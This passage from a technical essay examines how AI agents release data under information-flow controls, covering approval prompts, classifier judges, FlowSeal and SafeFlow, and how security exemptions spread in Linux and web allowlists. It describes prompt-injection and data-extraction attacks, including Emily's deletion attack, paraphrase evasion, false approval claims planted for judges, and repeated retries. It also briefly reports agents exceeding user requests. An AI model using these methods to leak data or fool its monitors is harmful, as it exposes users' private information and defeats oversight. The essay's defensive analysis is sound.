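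The order of the lines matters more, because the rule checks trust before it compares readers and so allows an agent with a trusted context to send data to anyone. For example, an agent may have read only files from a private GitHub repository, which GitHub's server labels private but trusted. If the agent then posts a file to a Teams channel by mistake, line 4 allows it, even if all the labels are correct and nobody in the channel has access to the repository.

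Line 4 is a standing exemption. It limits who can influence a release, but not what the agent sends, where it sends it, or when. A stricter rule would compare the readers in both contexts and ask the user whenever someone lacked permission. Users would have to answer more questions when they meant to share something, but a mistake by the model could no longer release data without the system asking them first.

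Injected text can't use line 4, but it can still lead to the question in line 6, and robustness then depends on the user's answer. The rule doesn't check whether the message is trustworthy, so an attacker could have the agent post a link to a fake login page if the message's label permitted every channel member to read it. The rule also doesn't cover people who join the channel later and read old messages.

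### When: conditions and single-use releases

Some releases of information are safe only before or after another event. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a software key that a company releases once it has received payment. In another example, a program has an encrypted secret and the one-time pad that decrypts it. Either is harmless alone, but together they reveal the secret, so a policy could permit the release of one only if the program hasn't released the other. If two exempt components hold one each, they need a shared record of past releases to enforce this condition.

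*Agent libOS* describes a much narrower permission than Microsoft's trusted-context line. When an agent wants to send sensitive data to a recipient that needs special permission, the system can ask a person to approve one exact release. The permission is valid only for:

- the process making the request, and the operation it requested;
- the recipient, as identified in a list that the agent can't change;
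- the exact content, which the system checks with a digest, a short code computed from the content;
- the versions and labels of the data used to produce it;
- the limits set for the current task;
- a fixed period.

The agent can't pass the permission to another process. If the model changes a word after approval, the digest no longer matches. Binding the permission to versions and labels also guards against attacks like Taylor's, in which another program put Secret material into a file that a trusted program was copying. An operation with several recipients has to declare all of them, so approval for one can't cover the others.

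The two mechanisms compare as follows:

| Limit | Microsoft's trusted-context line | Agent libOS release |
|---|---|---|
| content | any message | one exact message |
| recipient | any channel the agent can use | one identified recipient |
| number of uses | unlimited | one |
| time | while the context is trusted | until a deadline |
| data that was too untrusted to send | not relevant, since the context is trusted | still blocked |

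The last row reflects how Agent libOS separates confidentiality from integrity. An operation can require a minimum level of integrity, and permission to release sensitive data never waives that requirement. The original data also keeps its label after the release, so the agent needs a new permission to write another message from the same file. Permanently lowering the file's label requires a separate administrative right for that file, and the model's memory tools can't request that right.

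Crashes complicate single-use permissions. Agent libOS reserves the permission before it sends anything, and restores it if it can establish that sending never began. If the message may have gone out, it treats the permission as used and doesn't retry automatically. An approved message might therefore never arrive, but a restart won't send it twice.

In an evaluation of the whole system on 33 tasks, the paper reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful denials, out of 119 in each case. The evaluation doesn't show how well single-use releases would withstand determined attackers. The design also can't stop a recipient from forwarding a message. Dongol's example of Alice's reply, where approving one exact text revealed whether a private value matched it, seems to apply here too.

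A single-use permission would suit an analyst who needs a public version of a confidential report, because it would release only one draft. It would be impractical for a credential proxy that adds a key to thousands of requests a day, because nobody could approve each request.

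## Letting a person or a model approve a release

Labels record where data came from, but they can't show whether a sentence still reveals any of it. When an analyst's agent turns a confidential report into a public one, the draft keeps the report's label even if nothing confidential is left in it, so someone has to read the draft and decide whether to release it. Many designs send this decision to an approver. The ACCAT Guard showed each downward message to an officer, and Microsoft's rule for Teams asks the user.

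A person or model that approves releases is an exempt component, because approval lets data go where its label would otherwise forbid. People and models both read text that an attacker may have influenced, and nobody can fully examine how either one decides.

### How often people approve

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that constant requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic first addressed this with a sandbox, which cut prompts sharply because users were asked only when a program tried to reach something outside it.

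Users accepted 93% of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful reviewers could also produce such high rates, because most of the commands were probably harmless. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may have rejected plans simply because they wanted the work done differently.

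A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The company also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a model approves or blocks actions for the user. The published totals give this breakdown:

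| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with habituation, but habituation explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough. The results may exaggerate how careless people are in ordinary work, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. The experiment also used shell commands, which are harder to interpret than a question about who may read a message.

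### What an approval prompt has to show

A prompt that shows only a command or a message leaves out most of what the approver needs. Suppose Alex's agent wants to tell Marco that the meeting is on Thursday, after reading Priya's sales preview. A prompt with the text and Marco's address looks routine. A better one would show:

- the exact message and its attachments;
- the restricted source, which is Priya's preview, and the people who may read it;
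- the new reader, Marco, who isn't on that list;
- whether untrusted text was in the context when the agent made the request.

Alex can then check specifically whether the message reveals anything from the preview. If the recipient is a group, the prompt should list the people who would gain access, as Microsoft's rule does.

The scaffold should fill in these details from its own records. An agent that writes its own request can describe a dangerous action as routine, and injected text may have suggested that description. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its classifier reads so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A prompt for a person could still include the agent's stated purpose if the prompt clearly labels it as the agent's claim.

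The approver also needs the right to release the data. In Myers and Liskov's scheme, Priya would have to approve the release of her figures, even though Alex runs the agent. Asking Priya takes longer, but Alex may not know why she left Marco off the list.

### Approving once or every time

Most people tired of prompts look for a way to answer them permanently. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports 5% for rules that allow any command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

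NVIDIA wants approval every time an action would break the sandbox's isolation, and says that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." If an approval is reused, it can cover a different action later. For example, a user might approve a command that runs `tests.py`, and the agent might then rewrite the file to upload a password. The old approval would still apply because the command line hasn't changed.

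Models make a similar mistake when they interpret consent. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and approving one action doesn't mean approving the next similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

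Asking every time makes habituation worse, so developers must choose which approvals can last. A standing approval is an exemption, so the limits from the previous section apply to it. GAAP stores each answer for a single data item and recipient, which lets code check whether a later disclosure matches, but code can't check that a later run of Python will do what an earlier run did.

Each release of free text needs a new decision, because the text changes each time. *Agent libOS* enforces this with single-use permissions. Just before sending, it also rechecks everything the permission depends on, in case something changed after the person looked at the preview.

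### A model that declares text safe

Since people miss so much, some researchers let a model decide instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which does this for personal information. The paper first shows why the agent itself shouldn't be the judge. In one scenario, an agent holds Mark's mental health records, and his ex-wife Emily wants them. She puts a mixture of true and false entries on a shared page and asks the agent to delete those that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing about Mark, but Emily can tell which entries are true from the ones it leaves. This attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent with detailed instructions for checking consent.

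FlowSeal moves the decision out of the conversation:

1. The data's owner, or software that reads existing access lists, registers the sensitive records and who may receive them.
2. Code outside the agent intercepts every tool call and tracks which records the agent has read.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code looks up the recipient. It allows trusted recipients and blocks blacklisted ones.
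4. For everyone else, it calls a separate model with two inputs, the protected records and the exact text that the agent wants to send. The model answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

If the checking model answers BLOCKED, the agent can ask the owner for consent, naming the records, the recipient, the purpose and the channel. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. Their guarantee therefore depends on this model, which is exempt from the flow controls.

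They tested FlowSeal mainly on 105 scenarios, each run three times, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent. It leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across eight sets of attacks, and 2.3% in the deletion attack. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the defences that rely on instructions to the agent. The researchers then replaced the checker's answers with a fixed one. The leakage figures here come from an attack in which Emily asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document:

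| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The checker is clearly useful, since it prevents most of the leakage and lets most harmless messages through. But some leakage remained even when it blocked everything, so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence about its accuracy. The 0% figure overstates the harm from blocking, because the simulated owners ignored every request for consent.

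FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records that owners had agreed to share, while four other defences delivered 61.0–85.6%. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the agent asking for consent less often. A real user would probably notice that the system withheld two-thirds of the disclosures they had approved, and would have a reason to turn it off.

In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of items under a defence in which a model only gives advice, and none under FlowSeal. The test counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word, so it would have missed paraphrased leaks.

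### Showing the attacker's text to the judge

Researchers disagree about how much of what an agent has read to give as evidence to a model that approves its actions. Štorek and colleagues use GIF's flow estimates to select the one to three passages that most influenced a proposed action. They give a model these passages, the user's task and the action, and the model answers Allow or Deny.

They compared this with giving the same model the full transcript, using four models and three benchmarks for prompt injection and privacy leaks. Scores with the highlighted version were 0.97 to 1.22 times those with the full transcript. With one passage, the highlighted version used 27–37% as many tokens on the two prompt injection benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gained the most. With three passages, it matched GPT-5.5 on those two benchmarks at less than one eightieth of the cost. These ratios compare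 one model judge with another, so a judge can have a high ratio and still miss many attacks.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent read. If a file contains an instruction to upload passwords, the classifier never sees it, but can still recognise the upload as something the user didn't request. Including the files and web pages made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

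Without tool results, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. This is a bigger problem for information-flow control, because the classifier can't compare an outgoing message with the private file it may have come from.

GIF gives the judge that evidence. But in a successful attack, the most influential passage is probably the attacker's, so the judge reads the same text that fooled the agent. The benchmark attacks targeted the agent, but an attacker who expects a judge can also add a sentence aimed at the judge, such as a false claim that the user has already approved the payment.

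In Anthropic's first evaluation, its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. The last figure represents about nine misses, so the rate is uncertain. The classifier has two stages, and the first is faster and errs towards blocking. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. The second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, and allows most of the harmless calls along with a few dangerous ones.

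In later tests, Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier directly. Anthropic says changes made after the first round reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. OpenAI's equivalent had more effect in the same test, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

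### Models that can't authorise a release

Other designers accept help from models but don't let them release anything. *SafeFlow*, by Dai, Ying and colleagues, defends teams of agents and is separate from the SAFEFLOW protocol with the trusted verifier. It deals with harmful requests that a planner has split into innocent-looking steps. For example, one agent reads a credential, a second rewrites the text and a third sends it to an outside address. SafeFlow carries labels such as "credential access" from each step to the next and holds back irreversible actions until the whole sequence is ready to check.

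Fixed rules then block any path from protected data to an outside recipient unless the action is necessary for the task and the recipient is authorised. A model can point to evidence, but its explanation "cannot clear a taint", meaning it cannot remove a label.

On four benchmarks of harmful tasks and attacks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents completed 88.9–92.4% of harmless tasks with SafeFlow and 93.6–96.5% without a defence. When the researchers disguised labels, split tasks further or hid the real target of a tool call, 22.7% of attacks succeeded.

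The remaining failures show how much influence the models still have. Models assign the first labels, plan the subtasks and reconstruct what happened at each step, and the rules rely on those records. If a model fails to label a credential, the rules have nothing to block, and the effect is the same as if the model had approved the release. Planting false claims of authorisation in text that the defence's own model reads raised the attack rate only from 12.7% to 15.4%, so SafeFlow does stop a model from arguing away a label once it has been assigned.

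*Agent libOS* avoids more of this dependence because its runtime maintains the labels and an administrator's list identifies the recipients. Its records of past actions can explain a decision but never authorise one. A person's approval of a release doesn't replace the other permissions the action requires. All 12 workflow runs with a real model were safe and completed the task, but 12 runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail.

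### Does a narrow question make a model reliable?

Shim and colleagues argue that their checker is accurate partly because its job is limited. It compares two texts and gives one of two answers, and the attacker can't stop the code from calling it. Their results support this. The agents they tested failed mostly because they didn't recognise that a request concerned private data, and the checker doesn't have to judge that.

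However, fixing the number of inputs doesn't make their contents safe. The attacker can't write to the checker directly but can influence what the agent proposes to send. Emily could ask for a paraphrase, a translation or a story in which a character has Mark's diagnosis. Shim and colleagues found that paraphrases were the checker's main weakness. They also expect trouble from attacks that split one fact among several messages, each of which looks harmless on its own.

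A proposed message could contain instructions for the checker. FlowSeal's threat model excludes prompt injection, so its leakage figures don't cover this. The threat model for an agent that reads strangers' email has to include it. A protected record may also be an email from an attacker, in which case both of the checker's inputs, the message and the record, contain hostile text.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a checker misses 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.93ⁿ, or 20% for three attempts, 52% for ten and 77% for twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. FlowSeal's agents often rewrote a blocked message and tried again, which is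 convenient for honest work but also gives an attacker another attempt.

Fixed tests can't show how well a checker would withstand this kind of search. An isolated checker is still a model, so Peters-Gill and colleagues' warning about attackers who adapt to their target applies here too. A narrow question is a good reason to use a model as a filter, but it isn't enough to justify letting the model release a merger plan.

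### Combining checks, models and people

The safest arrangement lets a model block a release but never lets its approval replace a missing permission. The scaffold permits an action that sends data only if

F ∧ ¬V ∧ (L ∨ H)

- F means that no fixed prohibition applies and the action meets its integrity requirements.
- V means that a model has objected.
- L means that the labels already permit every recipient to read the data.
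- H means that a person with the right to release the data has approved this exact release.

If the labels permit a message, it needs no approval. Neither a person nor a model can override a fixed rule, such as a ban on sending passwords to unknown addresses, when answering an approval prompt. The labels don't permit publishing the analyst's public report, so a model checks it for remaining confidential details and then a person approves the final text.

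The testers' results support using both a person and a classifier. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The testers alone would have stopped 143. But 110 commands would have passed both, so the most damaging actions need a fixed prohibition, like the company-wide ones NVIDIA recommends. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argues for fixed limits on files, network access and execution instead of relying only on prompts and model safeguards.

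A model's rejection of a release should be final for that request. If the user can override it with one click, the decision goes back to someone who may be approving by habit. Auto mode is stricter about sending code or secrets to outsiders, and users who still want to do it have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

This rule works only if the labels are correct, because L allows data to leave without anyone checking it. The model and its inputs also have to stay separate from the agent, and the scaffold should count failed attempts. Prompts have to be rare and short enough for a person to check. A person can compare a three-line message with one email, but is unlikely to find one confidential sentence in a forty-page draft, especially if an attacker has hidden it. If nobody is available, the release has to wait.

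When approval prompts are frequent, the evidence favours using a model over relying on a tired person. Developers might therefore let a model approve releases on its own if the data is of limited value, the recipients are known and a mistake would do little lasting harm. They should restrict that model as they would any other exempt component. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

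## How exemptions spread over time

An exemption that is narrow when developers grant it may cover more data or more programs a few years later. Broad defaults, catch-all privileges, growing allowlists or habit can cause this. The best evidence comes from Linux and the web, where source code and security policies are public and researchers can count them.

### Broad defaults in SELinux

SELinux, which came from the US National Security Agency, adds type enforcement to Linux. Each process runs in a domain, and a policy specifies what each domain may do. Red Hat's *Targeted Policy Overview* describes the original "strict" policy, in which every process and file belongs to a specific domain and the rules address every interaction individually.

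Developers of Fedora, a free version of Linux, tried SELinux's strict policy in Fedora Core 2. Walsh (2004) recalls in a September message, *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, that they found hundreds of problems in it. SELinux also clashed with the rest of the system when users customised their machines in unexpected ways. The Fedora Project concluded that one strict policy could not suit so many environments, because any installation other than the default would have needed a local expert.

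Fedora Core 3 therefore came with a "targeted" policy. It restricted about ten domains, mostly for programs that listen on the network, such as the web server. Most other processes ran in a domain called `unconfined_t`, where ordinary Unix permissions still applied but SELinux restricted almost nothing. The strict policy remained available as an alternative (Edge, 2004, *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*). Red Hat left the strict policy out of its commercial version. An example in the company's guide shows even `sshd`, the program that accepts remote logins, running unconfined.

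A default like this spreads an exemption to programs that nobody has considered. A new program is likely to fail under the strict policy until someone writes rules for it, but under the targeted policy it runs unconfined from the start, without anyone having to approve an exemption. FIDES has a similar default for confidentiality, since it treats the output of any unlabelled tool as public.

But the change also gave many more computers some protection. In Fedora Core 2, users had to request SELinux with a setting when they started the installer. In Fedora Core 3 it was on by default, as Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* reports. The strict policy restricted more programs, but probably on very few computers.

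### CAP_SYS_ADMIN as a catch-all

Linux divides the powers of root, the Unix administrator account, into pieces called capabilities, so that a program can have only the ones it needs. For example, `CAP_SYS_TIME` lets a program set the clock. Version 3.2 of the kernel had 36 capabilities, and one, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, had become a catch-all.

Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted the places in the kernel's source code that check for a capability. He also made a narrower count without device drivers and code for processors other than x86, so that repeated checks there wouldn't distort the result. In 2019 he added a figure for a newer kernel in LWN's *Comments on "CAP_SYS_ADMIN"*.

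| Linux version | Code included | `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` checks | All capability checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | no drivers, x86 only | 23 | 147 | 16% |
| 3.2 | no drivers, x86 only | 167 | 552 | 30% |
| 3.2 | everything | 451 | 1,167 | 39% |
| 5.2 | everything | not given | not given | just over 45% |

Between versions 2.2 and 3.2, `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` accounted for 144 of the 405 checks added in the narrower count, or 36%.

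Kerrisk attributes the growth to how developers choose a capability. A developer adding a privileged feature has to pick one from the list, with little guidance and no central authority to ask. System administrators will probably use the feature, so a capability with "admin" in its name looks like a safe choice. Creating a new capability for every feature isn't practical, because administrators would have too many to manage.

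An exemption's name probably affects how widely it spreads. `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, which covers network administration, had 395 uses in Linux 3.2, all in networking code.

When developers put a new power under an existing capability, every program that already has the capability gains that power, without anyone granting a new exemption or editing an old one. Similarly, an agent with permission to use every tool on a server can gain the ability to send email if the server's developers add a tool that does so.

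Some developers who commented on Kerrisk's article defended `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` as a catch-all. One had always looked through the other capabilities before adding a privileged operation, and almost never found a better fit. Another preferred new powers to go into `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` because people already knew it was almost as powerful as root. If kernel developers put them into narrower capabilities, his restricted programs could gain dangerous powers with the next update. That is a good reason to have one category that everybody treats as dangerous, but it helps only if few programs need that category. Kerrisk points out that so many operations require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` that privileged programs are more likely to receive it than any other capability. A malicious program with it has several ways to gain all the others.

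Kerrisk's figures are counts of capability checks in the source code, so they show that the exemption came to permit more, but not whether more programs had it.

### Allowlists on the web

Content Security Policy is a browser feature that limits the damage from cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone gets their own script into another site's page. A site sends the browser a list of hosts that its pages may load scripts from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. Each entry exempts everything the host offers, as in a sandbox's network allowlist.

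Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 100 billion pages for Content Security Policies (CSPs). They found 26,011 distinct policies across roughly 1.68 million hosts. On 99.34% of those hosts, the policy gave no protection against cross-site scripting.

| Policies | Number | Allow any script written into the page | List an unsafe host | Attackers can bypass |
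|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 26,011 | 84.38% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| enforced, and meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 87.63% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| without obviously unsafe settings | 2,437 | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

Long allowlists explain only part of this. Most of the policies contained `unsafe-inline`, a setting that lets the browser run any script written directly into the page, including one that an attacker has put there. Without it, sites that had always written their scripts this way would have had to rewrite much of their code. It is a broad exemption like `unconfined_t`, and a site can adopt it from the start. The bottom row better indicates the harm from the allowlists themselves, because it excludes policies that use `unsafe-inline` or allow scripts from any host.

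A listed host can be unsafe without being malicious. Some hosts return data as a script and let the requester choose the function name it starts with. An attacker who can inject a tag into a page can request such a script from a listed host and put their own code in place of the function name. The browser runs the code because it came from an approved host. This feature does no harm on the host's own site, so its operators have no reason to remove it. Of the 15 hosts that appeared most often in the policies, 12 allowed a complete bypass, and two more allowed one when combined with another common setting.

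Every entry adds to the risk. If each host has a probability p of offering something an attacker can use, and the hosts are independent, the probability that a list of n hosts has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each host independently has a 5% chance of allowing a bypass, the chance that at least one does is 46% for a list of 12 hosts and 92% for a list of 50. The median list had 12 hosts and the longest had 512. The real risk per host was evidently higher than 5%, since the researchers could bypass 94.8% of the policies with 12 entries.

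Weichselbaum and colleagues studied the policies at a single time, so their figures don't show whether the lists grew. A site may have needed 12 hosts from the start. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over several years. They describe site operators' long struggle to restrict content at all. They also found that attackers could bypass seemingly secure lists through expired or misspelled domains. If a listed domain lapses, an attacker can buy it, and the old entry then exempts the attacker.

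An agent's allowlist can become less safe in the same way without anyone editing it. From the start, its entries may also permit more than anyone intended, as with the package registry in the Hugging Face incident.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way breaking a rule becomes normal within an organisation. The organisation relaxes a safety rule and nothing bad happens, so it relaxes the rule again, and eventually its staff no longer think of relaxing it as an exception. People have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

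In the Embrace The Red essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the term "normalization of deviance" to a "gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs", especially in agents. A language model is an unreliable component, but each task that goes well makes checking the next one seem less necessary. In a comment on the essay with the same title, Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while no attack has caused spectacular economic harm.

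A period without incidents is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. If an exemption has a 1% chance of causing a leak each month, the chance of a year without one is 0.99¹², or about 89%. A team that sees no leak for a year has learned little about whether the monthly risk is 1% or zero. This calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but the exemption may have caused no leaks because no attacker has found it yet.

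### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring this habit in AI agents. It analysed how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which let users replace approval prompts with full automatic approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
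| turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned which tasks the agent can do alone. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

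But users learn more about an agent's reliability than its security from successful tasks. The finished work looks the same whether or not the agent also sent a password to a stranger. Interrupting is also better suited to correcting mistakes than to preventing leaks, because a user can stop an agent that has misunderstood a task and start again, but can't recall a message it has already sent. The most common reason Anthropic found for interruptions was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

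Complacency is a second possible explanation. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as slight, so the increase is weaker evidence that closer monitoring replaces the lost approvals.

A third possible explanation is that the people who reach 750 sessions differ from other users from the start. The data covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions meant averaging about five a day. For example, a fifth of new users might always approve everything automatically, while the rest never do. If that fifth were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 40% of the users who get there. The curve would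 then rise as Anthropic reports without anyone becoming more trusting. Following the same people over time would distinguish this from a real change in behaviour.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both of these other explanations. The researchers asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 kinds of work. Lasting differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation and the kind of work only 2.1%, so the mix of users matters a great deal. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve actions without looking closely, and the researchers found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards.

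Awareness of the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The most worrying result for information-flow control is that developers gave the least scrutiny to access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review, compared with 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

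The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show that anyone's habits changed. Its sample came from social media, referrals and a paid panel. A much smaller survey of 21 software engineers, reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026), is suggestive because their preferences for oversight changed over time. Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy by recording which commands a user approves and rejects. It could become stricter after a rejection, but it could also turn habitual approvals into a standing exemption.

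Anthropic's data isn't enough to determine which of the three explanations is right, and all three probably contribute. In every case, a rule that relies on the user to approve a release gives no protection in a session set to approve everything automatically.

### Why exemptions are easy to grant

When a check blocks a task, someone immediately notices a problem, such as a late report or a web page that doesn't load, and an exemption fixes it. Harm from the exemption is uncertain and may come years later, often to somebody else.

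Suppose an exemption brings a benefit b today and has a probability p of causing a loss L later. The organisation gains on average only if b > pL, but a decision-maker who expects to bear only a share s of the loss gains whenever b > spL. For example, an exemption that unblocks a report might save $200 in staff time and have a one in a thousand chance of causing a $1 million leak. The expected loss is $1,000, so the organisation should refuse. An employee who expects to bear 5% of any loss counts it as $50 and grants the exemption.

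The person who grants an exemption often gets the benefit while other people carry most of the risk. Kernel developers who choose `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` for a new feature get to finish it, and the people who run Linux machines carry the risk. A web developer who adds a host to an allowlist gets the page working, but an attack would mostly harm the site's visitors. Someone who turns on automatic approval for a coding agent has more to lose, since the agent may delete their own work, but colleagues and customers are also at risk if the agent has access to their messages and records.

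Whoever removes an exemption may break something that people use, and will get no credit for any leak this prevents. Exemptions can therefore accumulate even if developers grant them slowly. If a team grants *a* exemptions per month and removes a fraction *r* of the existing ones each month, the total approaches *a*/*r*. A team that grants two per month will approach 200 exemptions if it removes 1% of the existing ones each month, or 20 if it removes 10%.

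Some exemptions that people grant under these incentives are reasonable. A strict rule can also do harm that is easy to overlook if people respond by turning the whole system off, and Fedora's developers had good reason to worry about this.

### Cases where exemptions shrank

Some programs that once ran in SELinux's unconfined domain were later confined. `sshd` ran unconfined in Red Hat's example, but a later guide, Fedora Project's *Security Enhanced Linux Targeted Policy*, lists it among the services that SELinux confines. The later policy kept the unconfined domain, but it also confined most programs that run as root to do a job for a user, such as the one that changes passwords. Fedora's developers could reduce the domain's use gradually because they wrote the rules for a service once and distributed them to everyone. A service like `sshd` also does much the same work on every machine,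 unlike the programs people choose to run for themselves.

Linux administrators can also replace some set-user-ID programs, which run with their owner's powers no matter who starts them. When the owner is root, a bug in such a program can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Linux Journal's *Making Root Unprivileged* gives the example of `ping`, which typically ran this way although it only needed to construct raw network packets. The `CAP_NET_RAW` capability allows this, and since Linux 2.6.24 an administrator can attach a capability to a program's file. With `CAP_NET_RAW` attached, `ping` still works but lacks the rest of root's powers.

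According to Serge Hallyn, who maintains the capabilities code, a program also loses such a capability when it starts another program. So an attacker who makes `ping` open a command shell doesn't get a privileged shell. But a capability could replace set-user-ID here only because the power `ping` needed had already been separated out. The change helps much less when a program needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. The example also doesn't show how many set-user-ID programs disappeared.

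Kernel developers have split some powers out of `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Version 2.6.37 added a separate capability for the system log, and version 5.8 added `CAP_PERFMON` for performance monitoring, because `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` was what the Linux man-pages' *capabilities* describes as "overloaded". For further splits, Kerrisk proposed that the kernel accept either the old capability or the new one, so that existing programs wouldn't break. Each program would then keep its broad exemption until somebody replaced it with the narrower one. Splitting also shrinks `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` only if developers remove powers faster than they add new ones. The share of checks that used `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` still rose after the system log got its own capability.

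On the web, Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing lists of hosts with single-use tokens, called nonces:

1. For each page it sends, the site generates a random value that nobody can guess.
2. It puts the value in the page's policy and on every script that belongs there.
3. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value.

An attacker who injects a script doesn't know the value, so the browser won't run the script, even if it comes from a well-known host. Anthropic's fix for Cowork's proxy is similar. The proxy now accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token.

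Nonces already existed, but fewer than 1% of the policies in the 2016 study used them. Many pages load scripts that load further scripts, which wouldn't have the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called `strict-dynamic`, which lets a trusted script pass its permission on to the scripts it adds. Site owners no longer have to maintain a list of hosts or rewrite every script that loads another. However, if an attacker tricks a trusted script into loading a file, that file also receives permission.

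A year later, in HITB's *We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, the researchers called the new approach "radically easier to deploy". They had designed it, so their judgement isn't independent, but they had also used it in a complex application. Ease of use seems to have mattered in the other cases too. `ping` works the same for its users without root's powers, and Fedora's users got the stricter rules without having to write them.

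### How strong the evidence is

Only Kerrisk counted one kind of exemption across several versions of the same system, and his counts cover a single capability out of 36. He chose it because its share had become the largest. Even if shares drifted at random, the one that ended up largest would usually have grown. Developers' habits explain the growth better than chance does, but one case chosen this way can't show how exemptions usually develop.

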